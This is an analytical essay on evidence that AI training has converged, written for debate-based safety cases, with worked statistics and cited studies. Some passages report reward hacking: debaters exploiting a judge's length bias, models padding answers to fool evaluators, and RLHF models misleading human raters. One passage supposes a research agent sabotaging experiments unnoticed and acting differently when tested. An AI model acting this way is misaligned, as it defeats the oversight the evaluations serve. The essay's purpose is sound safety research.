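exploitability of the pair = ½ × (best payoff player 1 could get against the current player 2 + best payoff player 2 could get against the current player 1)

This measure is zero only at an equilibrium. If x and y in the xy game must stay between −2 and 2, it equals |x| + |y|, so in the alternating run it would stay between 1 and 1.45 while the average payoff went to zero.

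Exploitability is much closer than a training curve to what the debate argument requires, because it measures how much the players could gain from any change of policy, large or small. In a zero-sum game, neither player can gain more than twice the pair's exploitability by changing its own policy.

Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly only in small games. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) does so for Kuhn poker, which has a three-card deck. With one standard algorithm, average exploitability fell from 0.0162 after 256 updates to 0.0036 after 4,096. Most claims that a run has levelled off come with no numerical rule for a plateau. The researchers set one, which required exploitability to stay at or above 0.02 over the last three checkpoints and vary by no more than 0.005. None of the eight runs met it.

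In larger games, researchers freeze one player and train an attacker against it. The frozen player is then part of the attacker's environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies. The attacker's average payoff minus the payoff from equilibrium play estimates the frozen player's exploitability. Apart from sampling error, this estimate is a lower bound, because the best possible attacker would do at least as well.

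Timbers and colleagues tested such attackers in games where they could calculate the true exploitability. In two small games, attackers based on neural networks found 86% to 97% of it. In a simplified version of Texas hold'em, their attacker found 99% for a player that moved at random, but only 69% for one that always called. A search method designed for poker found 65% for the random player and 99% for the caller. Each attacker missed about a third of one very weak player's exploitability, which is a good reason to try several kinds of attacker.

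The same experiments show how misleading ordinary matches can be. In Leduc poker, one of the small games, a player trained for 100,000 games lost 0.72 per game to a much stronger program. A perfect attacker would have won about 2.4 per game against the trained player, slightly more than against one that moved at random.

A failed attack can also mean that the attacker's own training stalled. An attacker that always loses gets little or no signal about how to win, like a model that fails every attempt at a problem. This can distort comparisons between policies. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends using one attacker with fixed settings, but notes that the result still depends on how capable the attacker's learning algorithm is.

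### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The best-known attacks of this kind are on KataGo, a Go program trained by self-play that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze KataGo's weights and trained attackers against it. The attackers could query its neural network while planning moves, but couldn't see the weights. A new attacker would have lost almost every game to the full program, so the researchers started with earlier, weaker checkpoints and gradually gave KataGo more time to search ahead.

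Training the first attacker took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. When KataGo played without search, the attacker won 99.9% of games by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game. The researchers blocked that trick and trained another attacker, which learned to capture a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones. This "cyclic" attack won over 97% of games against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman, and training it took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker loses to human amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness rather than by playing better Go.

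Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added hand-written examples of cyclic positions to its training. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker, but further training of the attacker raised its win rate from 0% to 92%.
- The researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training a new attacker, for nine rounds.
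- They trained a Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the original design had caused the weakness.

New attackers beat all three, although the first two defences made attacks harder when the program searched more deeply:

| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original KataGo | 10 million | 72% |
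| KataGo trained on cyclic positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, separate new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, separate new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

In each round of the nine-round experiment, the researchers stopped training the defender when its win rate levelled off. With enough search, the defender usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones. Yet a separately trained attacker defeated the final defender with less than 5% of the defender's computing. The plateaus showed only that the defender had learned to handle the current attack, and it still had other weaknesses.

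Failed attacks were misleading here too. The defenders from rounds five, six and eight looked unusually robust because their own attackers did poorly against them. But the attacker from round nine beat every defender, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

Exploitability is arguably an unfair standard for judging self-play in Go. A perfect player could beat any imperfect one, so, as Timbers and colleagues point out, a strong player with one obscure weakness is as exploitable as a player that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs. The cyclic attack is still damaging by that measure, because it took little training to find and was simple enough for human experts to copy.

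The experiments show that a program can be extremely strong, and hold its own against all its earlier versions, without being close to equilibrium. They don't show that KataGo's training had converged, so they don't prove that converged training can end far from equilibrium. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play gets stuck in local equilibria because the model's only opponent shares its blind spots. They reached this explanation mainly by ruling out the original network design as the cause, and acknowledge that the cause could be deep learning more generally.

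### Accuracy curves from debate training

Researchers have only recently begun to train capable language models by debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first increase in a judge's accuracy from such training. The most detailed training curves so far come from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026), a Google DeepMind study of a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model trained on competition-style mathematics problems.

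The model played two roles with the same weights. As Alice, it wrote a solution, and as Bob, it wrote a short critique. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as the judge and voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was the fraction of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining fraction. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure accuracy.

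The study compared debate with two single-player methods. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), Alice faced the same judge without Bob. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checked Alice's answers against the correct ones, which gave an approximate ceiling on the other methods' performance.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | What happened to accuracy |
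|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | 72.6% | Rose, then fell while reward kept rising |
| Debate | 74.7% | Rose until about 40% of the way through, then levelled off |
| RLVR | 77.3% | Levelled off at a higher level |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. Its accuracy stayed level for the remaining 60% of the run, which is much better evidence of convergence than a curve that ends soon after it flattens. But the RLVR result, from a single run, suggests that the model could have learned to solve more of the problems, so the plateau probably doesn't mark the limit of the model's ability.

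The gap has at least two possible explanations. Debate may have reached an equilibrium in which Alice is less accurate, because her reward depends on convincing a fallible judge, or training may have stalled before reaching one. The researchers had cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep debate stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so slow learning may also have flattened the curve. They say they don't know why accuracy levelled off.

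Kenton and colleagues recognised that a stable win rate wouldn't show whether the players had stopped learning, so they played each checkpoint against opponents from 5% of the training run earlier and 5% later. Alice kept improving against a fixed Bob until about 40% of the way through training, and Bob against a fixed Alice until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and the researchers saw no clear cycling.

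This is good evidence against fast cycling. In the xy game, a slightly later version of either player always does at least as well against the current opponent, so a fast cycle would look like endless progress. In a slow cycle, neighbouring checkpoints could differ too little to notice, but matches between distant checkpoints would be more likely to reveal the cycle. Matches between checkpoints from one run can't reveal a strategy that the run never found.

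The result also depends on the researchers' cap on critique length. Without it, Bob soon won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. In a blog summary with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that accuracy collapsed in those runs. The main runs capped critiques at between 50 and 150 words, so their plateau is evidence only about debates with short critiques.

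Results from other groups suggest that the shape of the curve depends heavily on the judge and the questions:

- In the study where the critic learned to attack every proposal, accuracy with a weak judge finished between RLVR and a version with no critic. With a judge as capable as the debaters, *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* found no clear separation between the methods.
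- *Debate with self play best of n optimization* imitates training by generating up to 20 proposals and keeping the most persuasive. On ten programming problems, adding a critic stopped this selection from lowering accuracy. Selecting the best critiques as well brought no statistically significant gain.
- Brown, Kirch and colleagues began with models trained to answer incorrectly. Debate training restored accuracy on most topics, but much more slowly on health questions, where the prompt told the models to keep answering wrongly. Longer debates slowed the recovery further. Health questions made up only about 14% of the training data, so an average over all topics could hide the slow recovery.

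These experiments use simpler games than the one in the debate safety case sketch. Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* presents the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate with reinforcement learning, to study how the debate's incentives can go wrong.

### Freezing one debater

Buhl and colleagues propose a best-response test for debate. Developers would freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If Alice's reward didn't fall significantly, they would count this as evidence that she hadn't been avoiding good strategies during training.

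The test is useful, but it covers only one side of the equilibrium. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors Alice always plays rock and Bob always plays paper. Bob already wins every game, so further training can't improve his results. Alice would therefore pass, even though she could win every game by switching to scissors. Developers should also freeze Bob and train Alice. This second test could help explain the plateau in Kenton and colleagues' study. If Alice's reward rose substantially against a frozen Bob, the pair hadn't reached an equilibrium.

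Kenton and colleagues trained Bob on solutions from a frozen model, rewarding him either for correctly judging whether a solution was right or for persuading the judge of the truth. He learned the first task fairly well and the second only slowly. Neither reward measures how much more he could have won in the original game by arguing against every solution, so the experiment doesn't estimate how exploitable Alice is.

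The choice of attacker matters as much in debate as in Go. If Bob starts from the same weights as Alice, he may share her blind spots or deliberately avoid the same strategies. Tseng and colleagues started some of their Go attackers from an early checkpoint to encourage variety, and one found a new weakness unrelated to ring-shaped groups. A debate developer could similarly start several attackers from different models and checkpoints. If one succeeded only by bullying the judge, that would still count against convergence, because the judge's verdict determines the reward. It would also suggest that honest play may not be the game's equilibrium.

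Even with a good attacker, it would be hard to show that the remaining gain is below about 0.00016, the limit in the worked debate example. If payoffs had a standard deviation of 0.5 across debates, measuring the average payoff with a standard error that small would take almost 10 million debates.

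## What spot checks of outputs show

The debate safety case sketch pairs diminishing returns with a check that the models' outputs look at least roughly reasonable. Reading outputs can reveal serious faults that a reward curve doesn't show. But it is a poor test of convergence, because a capable model writes reasonable answers long before its training ends and may stop writing them as training converges.

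### What a quick reading can rule out

A spot check means reading a small sample of outputs, so it works best for faults that affect many of them. If half of all outputs have a fault, a random sample of five will include at least one faulty output about 97% of the time. A reader would soon notice garbled text, answers that ignore the question, or the repetition that small transformers produce during a training plateau.

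The training signal can look good while such a fault develops. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) audited several methods that train a model on its own answers. In one run, Qwen3-8B was rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers to each mathematics problem. Late in the run, the share of majority answers that were correct rose from 77.9% to 85.1%, and the votes became more unanimous. Meanwhile, the share of test answers that hit the length limit rose from 47% to 96%. The model had collapsed into endless repetition, which anyone reading a few of those answers would have seen.

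A quick reading can also show that two debaters have settled into meaningless play. An estimator might give every claim a probability of 50%, or a critic might raise the same objection to every proposal. Such a pair could still be at a local equilibrium, if neither model could increase its reward by changing its policy slightly. A spot check that finds reasonable outputs therefore rules out this kind of bad equilibrium, but it doesn't show that training has converged.

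### Why most late checkpoints pass

For a capable pretrained model, nearly every checkpoint produces reasonable text. Suppose a converged model passes a spot check with probability 0.99 and an unconverged one with probability 0.95. If we start out 50% confident that the model has converged, a pass (likelihood ratio 1.04) raises our confidence to only 51%, while a fail (likelihood ratio 0.2) lowers it to 17%.

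Small samples also can't distinguish models whose accuracy differs by a few points. In the Google DeepMind study of debate training, peak accuracy was 2.6 percentage points lower with debate than with verified answers. A reader grading separate random samples would need about 4,200 answers from each model to detect a difference of that size 80% of the time.

Comparing two checkpoints' answers to the same questions is more sensitive, but can show changes that training didn't cause. Xu and colleagues ran an untrained model twice on 200 mathematics problems, taking the most likely token at every step each time. Nine answers went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. Most of these changes came from how the software batched requests. To show that behaviour has settled, a developer therefore needs to know how much the answers vary when the weights stay fixed.

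### How many outputs to read

If a model fails on a fraction f of its outputs, the probability of seeing no failure in n independent samples is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were above this bound, a sample with no failures would turn up less than 5% of the time.

| Samples, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
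|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure among 50 samples raises the bound to 9.1%.

These bounds apply only to the kinds of input that the samples represent. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of routine questions and 30% of hard ones. If 1% of the test questions are hard, its failure rate in testing is 0.4%, and a sample of 50 will show no failures 82% of the time. If 20% of the questions in deployment are hard, its failure rate there is 6.1%, which is above the bound calculated from a sample of 50 with no failures.

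The problem is worse for behaviour that depends on a rare opportunity. If one task in 10,000 gives a research agent an opportunity to sabotage an experiment unnoticed, a random sample of 300 tasks has about a 3% chance of including such a task. Testing 300 tasks that all offer this opportunity would be far more informative, although the agent might behave differently when the opportunity is artificial.

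The samples also have to be independent. Several answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so they contain less information than the same number of answers to different prompts. Xu and colleagues ran into this problem when testing whether self-training made a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The refusal rate seemed to fall by 10 percentage points when they used 10 prompts, but the fall disappeared when they used 50. With only 10 prompts, a changed response to one of them can move the rate by 10 points.

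Even 50 prompts gave unstable results. The researchers ran the larger test three times on the same saved checkpoints, with four answers per prompt. For one training method, the measured change in refusals was −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, and the −11.5 result was statistically significant. They therefore concluded only that any change was smaller than about 11 points, not that self-training had no effect.

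They also found that clustering among the answers made the variance of the refusal rate 1.8 to 2.8 times what it would have been with independent answers, so 200 answers gave about as much information as 71 to 111 independent ones. If a developer saw no failures in 200 answers that clustered this much, the upper bound on the failure rate would be roughly 2.7% to 4.2%, compared with 1.5% for independent answers. Adding prompts would help much more than adding answers to the same prompts. Similarly, debate would call for sampling more questions, because repeated debates on one question are likely to share the same mistakes.

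### How often wrong answers look right

The sampling bounds assume that readers recognise every failure. If they miss half of all failures at random, the bound doubles to about 12% for 50 samples and 2% for 300. If they never notice a certain kind of failure, reading more samples can't bound how often it occurs.

Mathematics is a good place to measure such mistakes because experts can usually tell whether a proof is correct. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science that poor mathematicians used to reveal themselves through poor writing, but that AI "has broken that signal". *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems available in May 2026 on ten research problems with unpublished solutions. At least two expert referees graded each of the systems' 39 solutions. For seven of the problems, at least one solution was essentially flawless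 or needed only minor revisions.

The referees often found that a solution covered the routine steps carefully but glossed over the hardest ones. Some solutions cited papers that did not contain the claimed results. Someone who read a few paragraphs of such a proof would probably see only sound work. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Abouzaid had already remarked on how hard it was to check an earlier round's results.

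Developers can use language models to check more outputs than people could read, but these judges also accept plausible mistakes. In *LemmaBench*, Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat (2026) had models prove lemmas from new research papers, then used the same models to judge the proofs. Experts reviewed 44 of the accepted proofs from the September 2025 round and found that 17% to 33% were wrong, depending on the model. The samples were small, and newer models may be better judges.

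Requiring several judges to agree can reduce such errors. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) passed a proof only if all three model judges did. The panel disagreed with the human grader in 121 of 1,000 cases, including 45 proofs that the panel passed and the human failed. In 32 of those 45, the human had given a borderline grade of 4 or 5, which the judges couldn't give, so they had to round up or down.

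Extra judges help less when they make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a specialised judging model made 84 errors with high confidence. The median verdict of three language models gave the same wrong answer in 73 of those cases. A developer who treated the four judges as independent would have been far too confident in their shared verdicts.

Human readers also have predictable weaknesses. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators trusted fluent, well-structured answers and often skimmed them for familiar names and terms. They filled in gaps themselves and had trouble spotting contradictions.

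Training on human approval could make these mistakes more common. The best-known evidence, now disputed, comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), a study of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people, or a model of their preferences, would rate highly. The paper cites earlier research in which people overlooked subtle errors, including a 2023 study by Gudibande and colleagues of models trained to imitate stronger ones.

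Their readers had three minutes to decide whether an answer about a long story was correct. The researchers compared questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Reward used in training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Based on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |

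Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that faults in the set-up caused much of this effect. The reward model did not receive the stories, and the model in training received only a short extract, which contained too little information to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. When they fixed both problems and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and higher reward no longer came with lower accuracy.

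The replication covered only one of the original study's three set-ups and did not repeat the human tests. Its results still make the study weak evidence that ordinary feedback training leads models to mislead people. The dispute has less effect on the acceptance rates measured before training, which suggest that hurried readers can miss over 40% of wrong answers even when the model hasn't been trained to win their approval.

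Reading answers one at a time can also miss a pattern across them, as happened in the critics' first attempt to reproduce the study. The results "looked reasonable on the surface", but the trained models chose the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. If the correct letters were in random order, an accurate model would give the same letter ten times in only about one of every 512 samples of ten answers. Counting the letters would have revealed the problem quickly, even to a reader who found each argument convincing.

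### How further training can make outputs worse

Overoptimisation occurs when a model continues to gain reward on an imperfect measure while its outputs get worse by the standard that the reward stood for. A simple example shows how this can happen. Let x measure how assertive a model's answers are, and suppose their true quality is x − x²/2, which is highest at x = 1. The judge is too fond of assertive answers and gives a reward of 2x − x²/2, which is highest at x = 2. Training starts at x = 0 with a learning rate of 0.01:

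| Step | Reward | Reward gained per step | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 69 | 1.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 1.96 | 0.0007 | 0.23 |
| 500 | 2.00 | 0.000002 | 0.01 |

At step 69, the answers are at their best and the reward is rising at a quarter of its original rate. Both signals in the safety case sketch are present, but a quarter of the total gain in reward is still to come. By step 500, training has converged and the answers are almost as poor as they were at the start.

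Researchers have measured similar curves by training a small reward model to imitate a larger one, which stands in for the true standard. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that Gao and colleagues found that the true reward first rises with the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, then declines. This divergence measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from the original. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

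Aouad and colleagues worked out how the best achievable result depends on the amount of preference data behind the reward. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence, the largest gain in true reward grows roughly as:

√(min(log M, K))

Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the original model gives no more true improvement and may do harm. More data raises the limit on true improvement only slowly, by about 22% from 10,000 comparisons to a million. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted dependence on data fitted the peak true reward well. The researchers obtained these peaks by selecting or reweighting answers from a fixed model, so they haven't yet tested the law on models whose weights change during training.

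A common response is to limit how far training can move the model from its starting point. This can keep the outputs good because it stops the model from reaching the optimum of the raw reward. Reasonable outputs from such a run are therefore almost no evidence about whether the model could earn more of that reward, which is the kind of gain the debate theorem limits.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, followed this process in models that wrote stories. In each comparison, a judge chose the better of two stories, and training made the model more likely to write stories like the winner. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on votes from Reddit users, tracked the models' progress with Elo ratings. One 4-billion-parameter model reached 803 points but had fallen to 501 by step 460. By the Elo formula, the rating judge would have preferred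 stories from the 803-point checkpoint about 85% of the time.

Larger writers peaked earlier when trained with judges that reasoned before giving a verdict. The 8-billion-parameter writer peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter writer around step 320, while the two smaller writers were still near their best at the end. Across eight matched comparisons, writers fell an average of 130 points from their peak with reasoning judges and 60 points with judges that answered immediately. A developer who stopped each run when the stories looked best would have stopped some of them long before the end.

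The judge that produced these ratings agreed with the Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human stories, but nobody tested whether people agreed with it about the trained writers' stories. High ratings could also hide a loss of variety. In one case, 94% of the stories from a top-rated checkpoint had the same opening line. A reader might not notice this from one story, but probably would after reading three side by side.

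Overoptimisation is sometimes obvious from a model's outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded when an evaluator answered questions about its solutions favourably. Accuracy improved at first, then fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had begun to repeat its final answer excessively and to add empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

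Stopping training early avoided the collapse but left the evaluator just as easy to fool. Giving the evaluator the correct answers to as few as 1% of the problems prevented the collapse, which suggests that the problem was the reward rather than the length of training.

An imperfect reward doesn't always make outputs worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every reward makes the numbers wrong but leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged. It also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues, who identified conditions under which quality rises throughout, falls throughout, or falls before recovering. The effect depends on whether the reward's errors favour outputs that training can make more common.

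### Reaching an optimum and reaching the intended one

A developer needs to know both whether training has reached an optimum of the reward and whether that optimum is the behaviour the developer intended. The answers can combine in four ways:

| | Training has reached an optimum | Training has not reached an optimum |
|---|---|---|
| The reward favours the intended behaviour | Outputs are good | Outputs may already look good |
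| The reward has an exploitable flaw | Outputs exploit the flaw, either obviously or persuasively | Outputs may look good, and may be better than at the optimum |

Reasonable outputs are possible in all four cases. Unreasonable ones can mean that training stopped too early or converged on a bad reward.

Buhl and colleagues treat convergence and correctness as separate key claims. But they offer reasonable outputs as evidence of convergence, and readers judge those outputs by whether they look correct.

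If the reward might be flawed, passing a spot check can count against convergence. Suppose an unconverged model passes 95% of the time, but a converged one passes only 50% of the time because it has learned to exploit the judge. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.53, which lowers a 50% confidence in convergence to about 34%. A fail has a ratio of 10, which raises the same 50% to about 91%. The developer therefore has to know something about the quality of the reward to tell whether a pass is evidence for or against convergence.

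Buhl and colleagues ask developers to support the claim about correctness by showing that human judgements contain little systematic error and that the model judge simulates those judgements accurately. They expect random errors to average out during training, so they worry about consistent biases, which debaters could learn to exploit. They suggest comparing human judgements with known answers in subjects such as mathematics, but warn that the results may not carry over to questions without checkable answers. These tests check the reward directly, so developers can run them before debate training begins.

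A spot check could replace much of this argument if people could reliably verify a superhuman system's answers, but they can't. If experts could verify 59 randomly chosen answers and found no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be just under 5%, the same error rate as in the worked debate example. That bound would hold for similar questions whether or not training had converged. People can still judge whether an answer looks reasonable, but training on a judge's verdicts also rewards wrong answers that look reasonable enough to win.

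## Combining the signals and testing them by further training

Even together, a flat curve and reasonable outputs are weak evidence of convergence, because a capable model that has stalled will often show both. A developer can usually learn more by training well past the apparent end of a run to see whether anything improves.

### How the evidence adds up

This table extends the earlier example of a flat loss curve, in which a developer starts out 50% confident that a run has converged. The probabilities are again invented for illustration:

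| Observation | Probability if converged | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat loss curve | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 66% |
| Reasonable outputs, given a flat curve | 0.98 | 0.9 | 1.09 | 67% |
| No gain in a continuation test, given both | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 90% |

The two signals in the debate safety case sketch raise confidence that training has converged by 17 percentage points, to 67%, and nearly all of that increase comes from the curve showing diminishing returns. The continuation test raises confidence by another 23 points, to 90%. If the test had found a gain from further training, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.1/0.8, and confidence would have fallen from 67% to 21%.

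These results depend heavily on the assumptions:

| Changed assumption | Confidence after both signals | After the continuation test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 90% |
| The developer starts at 20% | 34% | 70% |
| Only 5% of unconverged runs look flat | 95% | 99% |
| Half of converged models fail the spot check, because they exploit the judge | 51% | 83% |
| The continuation test is short, so 70% of unconverged runs pass it | 67% | 73% |

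The 99% is probably too high. If the few unconverged runs that look flat are all stalled, most of them would also pass the continuation test, and confidence would stay near 95%. Each probability has to account for the earlier observations.

Safety engineers call an argument with several separate lines of evidence "multi-legged". Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, compare such an argument to a system with two versions of a component, which keeps working if either version does. The comparison is reassuring only if the same fault is unlikely to affect both, which isn't true of a flat curve and reasonable outputs.

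A developer with records of many long runs could estimate some of these probabilities by counting how often improvement resumed after a flat stretch. Otherwise they are a matter of judgement. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes having language models act as a panel of experts, which makes such judgements easier to reproduce, though not necessarily more accurate.

Even 90% confidence is low for one step in a long argument. Buhl and colleagues present their claims as simply true or false, but say that a real safety case should preferably state them as probabilities. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examined a small part of a different safety case, with seven components that all had to hold, and found that 95% confidence in that part required 99.3% confidence in each component. Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*,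 offer a method that allows for claims that depend on each other. But if an argument depends on training having converged, no method can make the argument more certain than that claim.

### Stopping at the first quiet stretch

Training software often stops a run automatically when a curve appears to have levelled off. Under a patience rule, it stops training when the monitored number hasn't improved for a set number of epochs, called the patience, and keeps the best checkpoint so far. In an example from *Keeping Deep Learning Models in Check* (2024), a run with a patience of 20 epochs stops at epoch 70, and the model from epoch 50 is kept. With a patience of 40, the same run continues to epoch 140 and produces a better model at epoch 100.

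These rules grew out of early stopping, a way to prevent a network from overfitting, which means getting better on its training data but worse on new examples. The simplest version stops training as soon as the error on held-out data rises. Prechelt's *Early Stopping* shows why this is too hasty. One real error curve had 16 local minima before severe overfitting began, and the best was at epoch 205. Stopping soon after the first deep minimum, at epoch 45, would have missed a 1.1% improvement.

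Prechelt therefore tested 14 more careful rules, some of which waited until the held-out error had risen over several successive five-epoch strips. In 1,296 runs of small networks, one of the fastest rules matched the lowest held-out error found by any rule 59% of the time, and one of the slowest did so 80% of the time. The slower rules reduced error on new examples by about 4% on average but took about four times as long.

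For runs that never triggered the other rules, Prechelt stopped training when the average training error over five epochs was within 0.01% of the lowest value in those epochs. In the power-law example, with each step counted as an epoch, this rule would stop the run at about step 2,000, when the loss would be about 3.0 and still have 1.0 to fall. A precise numerical threshold can therefore be a very weak test if the window is short.

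Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, measured how much a patience rule can lower test performance. They trained small networks on 26 tables of data for 20,000 epochs, then worked out what would have happened if training had stopped after 20 epochs without improvement. They scored the networks by macro-F1, which gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. When they used this score only to choose the best checkpoint from the full run, one run in twenty fell at least 17% short of the best score on the test data. When they also used it to decide when to stop, one run in twenty fell at least 43% short. For image classifiers trained with the same loss, the corresponding shortfall was about 2% either way, so the effect varies a lot between tasks.

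A developer who stops at the first flat stretch is also more likely to mistake noise for convergence. Suppose noise gives each window of a still-improving run a 5% chance of looking flat. After 20 independent windows, there is a 64% chance that at least one has looked flat. If the developer keeps training until a window looks flat, every finished run will end with a flat stretch, whether or not it has converged. The flat curve then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the final confidence in the worked example drops from 90% to 83%.

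Statisticians know this problem from Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which samples from a probability distribution by taking a long series of random steps. In *Possible biases induced by MCMC convergence diagnostics*, Cowles, Roberts and Rosenthal (1997) studied a rule that stops sampling the first time two successive batches of draws have almost the same average. They showed that the rule biases the results even if the chain has converged before the first draw, because batch averages near the most common values are more likely to match. For batches of ten draws from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the rule's estimate of the mean would average 0.95.

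Their remedy is to use pilot runs to decide how much of a chain to discard, fix that number, and then base the results on a fresh run. A developer could similarly use one training run to choose its length and the convergence test, and a second run to apply them.

### Why early stopping answers a different question

Early stopping ends training when more of it no longer helps on new examples. Convergence, in the sense the debate argument needs, depends on whether the model could still do better on its training objective. Prechelt describes early stopping as ending training "before convergence", so further training can usually still lower the selected model's training loss.

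The two signals can conflict. In the earlier example of a judge that liked assertive answers too much, the model with the best answers could still gain reward, so the debate theorem wouldn't apply to it.

When a model trains on each example only once, as in most language-model pretraining, held-out loss and training loss measure nearly the same thing, so a flat held-out curve is open to the same doubts as a flat training curve. For debate, the relevant number is each player's payoff on new questions like those used in training.

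### Designing a continuation test

A run can pass a short continuation test even if much longer training would still lower its loss. Suppose the developer in the power-law example continues from step 100,000 and counts a fall in loss of less than 0.01 as no gain. Continuing for 10,000 steps would lower the loss by 0.009, so the run would pass. Continuing for 100,000 steps instead would lower it by 0.059, so the run would fail. A useful test probably has to at least double the length of the run.

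When a run has stalled near a saddle point, a longer test can detect a weaker downward curvature. Suppose the model starts a millionth of the way to the point where the fall in loss becomes visible. The escape-time formula then implies that 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 would reveal a downward curvature of about 0.014 or more. That test would miss the saddle in the earlier example, which has a curvature of 0.01.

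The learning rate also has to be high enough to change the model's weights noticeably, so a run whose schedule ended near zero can't just continue at its final rate. The developer should return to the rate used in the main part of the run, train there, and then lower the rate in the same way as before. The loss may jump when the rate goes up, so the developer should compare the original model with the further-trained one after both have gone through decay, as in the learning-rate decay test.

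An improvement counts as a gain only if it is larger than the ordinary variation between runs. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three 3-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random seeds had average benchmark scores of 54.0%, 54.3% and 54.5%. A 0.3-point gain on such a measure from a single continuation would be very weak evidence of improvement. The threshold for a gain also has to be small enough for the safety argument. A test that can only detect gains of 0.01 or more can't support the much smaller limit in the worked debate example.

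Whether further training appears to help can depend on what is measured. Ai2, the institute behind the Olmo models, resumed the reinforcement learning of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with more passes through the same data. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports gains of at least 4 points on the AIME mathematics exam and 20 on the instruction-following test IFBench. The extra training took 21 days on 224 GPUs (about 113,000 GPU-hours), according to an Ai2 statement quoted by VentureBeat. AIML-TUDA similarly extended the training of the smaller model to produce *Olmo 3.1 7B Think*, with about one more pass through the data and no other changes. Instruction following and safety improved, but reasoning stayed about the same, so a continuation test that measured only reasoning would have found little or no gain.

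Further training can also make a model worse. *EvoLM* (2025) found that the benefits of reinforcement learning levelled off after 4 to 8 passes through the data, or after 50,000 to 100,000 examples. With 350,000 or more examples, performance dropped sharply because the models' answers had grown too long for their context window. So if further training is used to test whether a model's behaviour has settled, a large drop should count as a failure.

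Passing a further-training test is evidence of convergence only for the kind of training that the test continued. *RLVE* (2025) started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose performance had levelled off after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on about 136,000 problems. Another 3,600 GPU-hours on the same problems raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by only 0.49 points. Switching to a new set of adaptive training environments raised it by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours. The plateau didn't mark the limit of what the model could learn, though the model may have been close to an optimum for the original problems, since new problems change the objective.

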